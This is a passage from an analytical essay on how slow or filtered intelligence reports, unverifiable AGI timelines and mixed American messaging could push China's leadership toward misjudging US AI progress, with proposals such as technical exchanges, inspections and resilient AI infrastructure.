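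Even two governments with accurate reports could have reason to sabotage each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game in which two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the game even less stable. The result depends on the payoffs the model assumes.

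### Too late to talk

In principle, a leader who gets accurate news late can still choose any option, but bargaining takes time and needs the other side's agreement. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official AI talks, which had lapsed since 2024. American officials hoped for at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit on 24 September. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), repeated delays instead squeezed AI into a meeting about trade and other issues. Four months had not been long enough for one separate round, even though neither government was in a crisis.

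Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that a deal between the two leaders would fit on one page. Even a one-page deal would need a way to check that both sides were complying. If Xi learned in March that the Americans might reach AGI by June, he probably could not get such an agreement in time. He could order a cyberattack without negotiating with Washington, although his agencies might also need months to get into the right networks.

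The CNAS study divides the competition into four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. A leader whose reports arrive late could negotiate as though both countries were still pursuing AGI when the Americans were already on the cusp of it. He would offer too little, and American officials might take this for indifference or bad faith.

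Stokes adds that the phases could blur together, because AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable". If nobody can tell when the United States has reached AGI, even an honest analyst can't report it on time, and a dishonest one can pick whatever date suits his ministry. A leader who meant to attack just before that point would have to guess when it would come, and might attack early to be safe.

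The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers this uncertain period more dangerous than AGI itself. She argues that states misjudge each other when they can't tell what a rival has built or what it intends. They then assume the worst and arm themselves, which frightens the rival. She concludes that a faster race could be safer if governments could follow it through published tests, computing use and companies' disclosures about their models.

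Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. Slow reporting is another difficulty for Kreps's proposal. If reports took four months to reach Xi, the delay would use up a tenth of a forty-month period of uncertainty, but in a four-month period he would learn nothing until it was over. Her published indicators would help Chinese analysts a good deal, but the analysts would still need their superiors to pass them on.

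Honest experts also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In the same 2025 volume, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. An official in Beijing could quote either accurately, but Kreps's timeline would reassure Xi and Brundage's would alarm him.

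### Going round the officials

Foreign governments can give China's leaders information that doesn't depend on one ministry, even though they can't reform the country's bureaucracy. An American president could speak directly to Xi. If several Chinese agencies each sent their own technical experts to the new US-China dialogue on AI, it could also inform them all at once, as the cable about Kennedy's assurance did in 1962. American officials had wanted a joint working group of people with both technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate.

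Technical exchanges would be harder for an official to filter than a diplomatic note. If ten Chinese scientists from different institutes watched a demonstration of an American model, one minister would have trouble playing it down to Xi. But the scientists would need Xi's protection, because other Chinese experts have been charged with spying after meeting foreigners.

Public evidence reaches even more people, but it has to measure the capabilities that matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting in the US Capitol where participants thought the usual test scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system could automate research or work alone for long periods. Publishing that kind of evidence would make it harder for Chinese officials to understate American progress.

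An American government that wanted to correct complacency in Beijing would stress how fast its companies were moving, but that message could also frighten Xi. A government that feared an attack would instead stress how little AGI could do against China's nuclear forces. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military power to an insecure rival. He admits that Washington has little influence over how AGI is described, because companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it.

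Xi might also suspect that any American message is a trick. Suppose he sees a 10% chance that the Americans are close to AGI, and their president assures him that they are not. If Xi thinks the president would always say this if it were true and nine times in ten if it were false, the assurance lowers his estimate only to 9%. Suppose instead that Chinese scientists could inspect American chips and electricity use, and that a company close to AGI could fool them only one time in five. A reassuring inspection would lower his estimate to 2%.

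Inspections of that kind would be very hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI look so alike that checking an agreement would expose commercial and military secrets. They expect companies to keep announcing their breakthroughs, but warn that the commercial work they publicize could hide military projects and so create suspicion.

Chinese coverage of Stokes's study shows how omissions can distort an American message. The study recommends talks with China that include AGI, and an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building it. Guancha reported in September 2026 that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It acknowledged that think tanks do not make American policy, but left out the recommendation for talks and Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option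 and the most likely to lead to war (quoted by the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*). An official could send Xi the Guancha article unchanged and still leave him more afraid of the United States than the study would have.

American leaders also contradict one another. In the same month that American AI executives asked for restraint, Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported both his remarks and Chinese experts' view that anxiety about China was distorting American policy. Mueller observes that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect, and that they believe the actions when the two conflict. If a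 president reassured Xi while racing to build AGI, Xi would judge him by the race, even if the reassurance were sincere.

Another approach would work even if Xi misjudged American progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival has less reason to try one. For example, a company with copies of its models in many places would lose little if sabotage wrecked a single data centre. Xi would still have to know that an attack was likely to fail, and he might have to hear this from the officers who had planned it.
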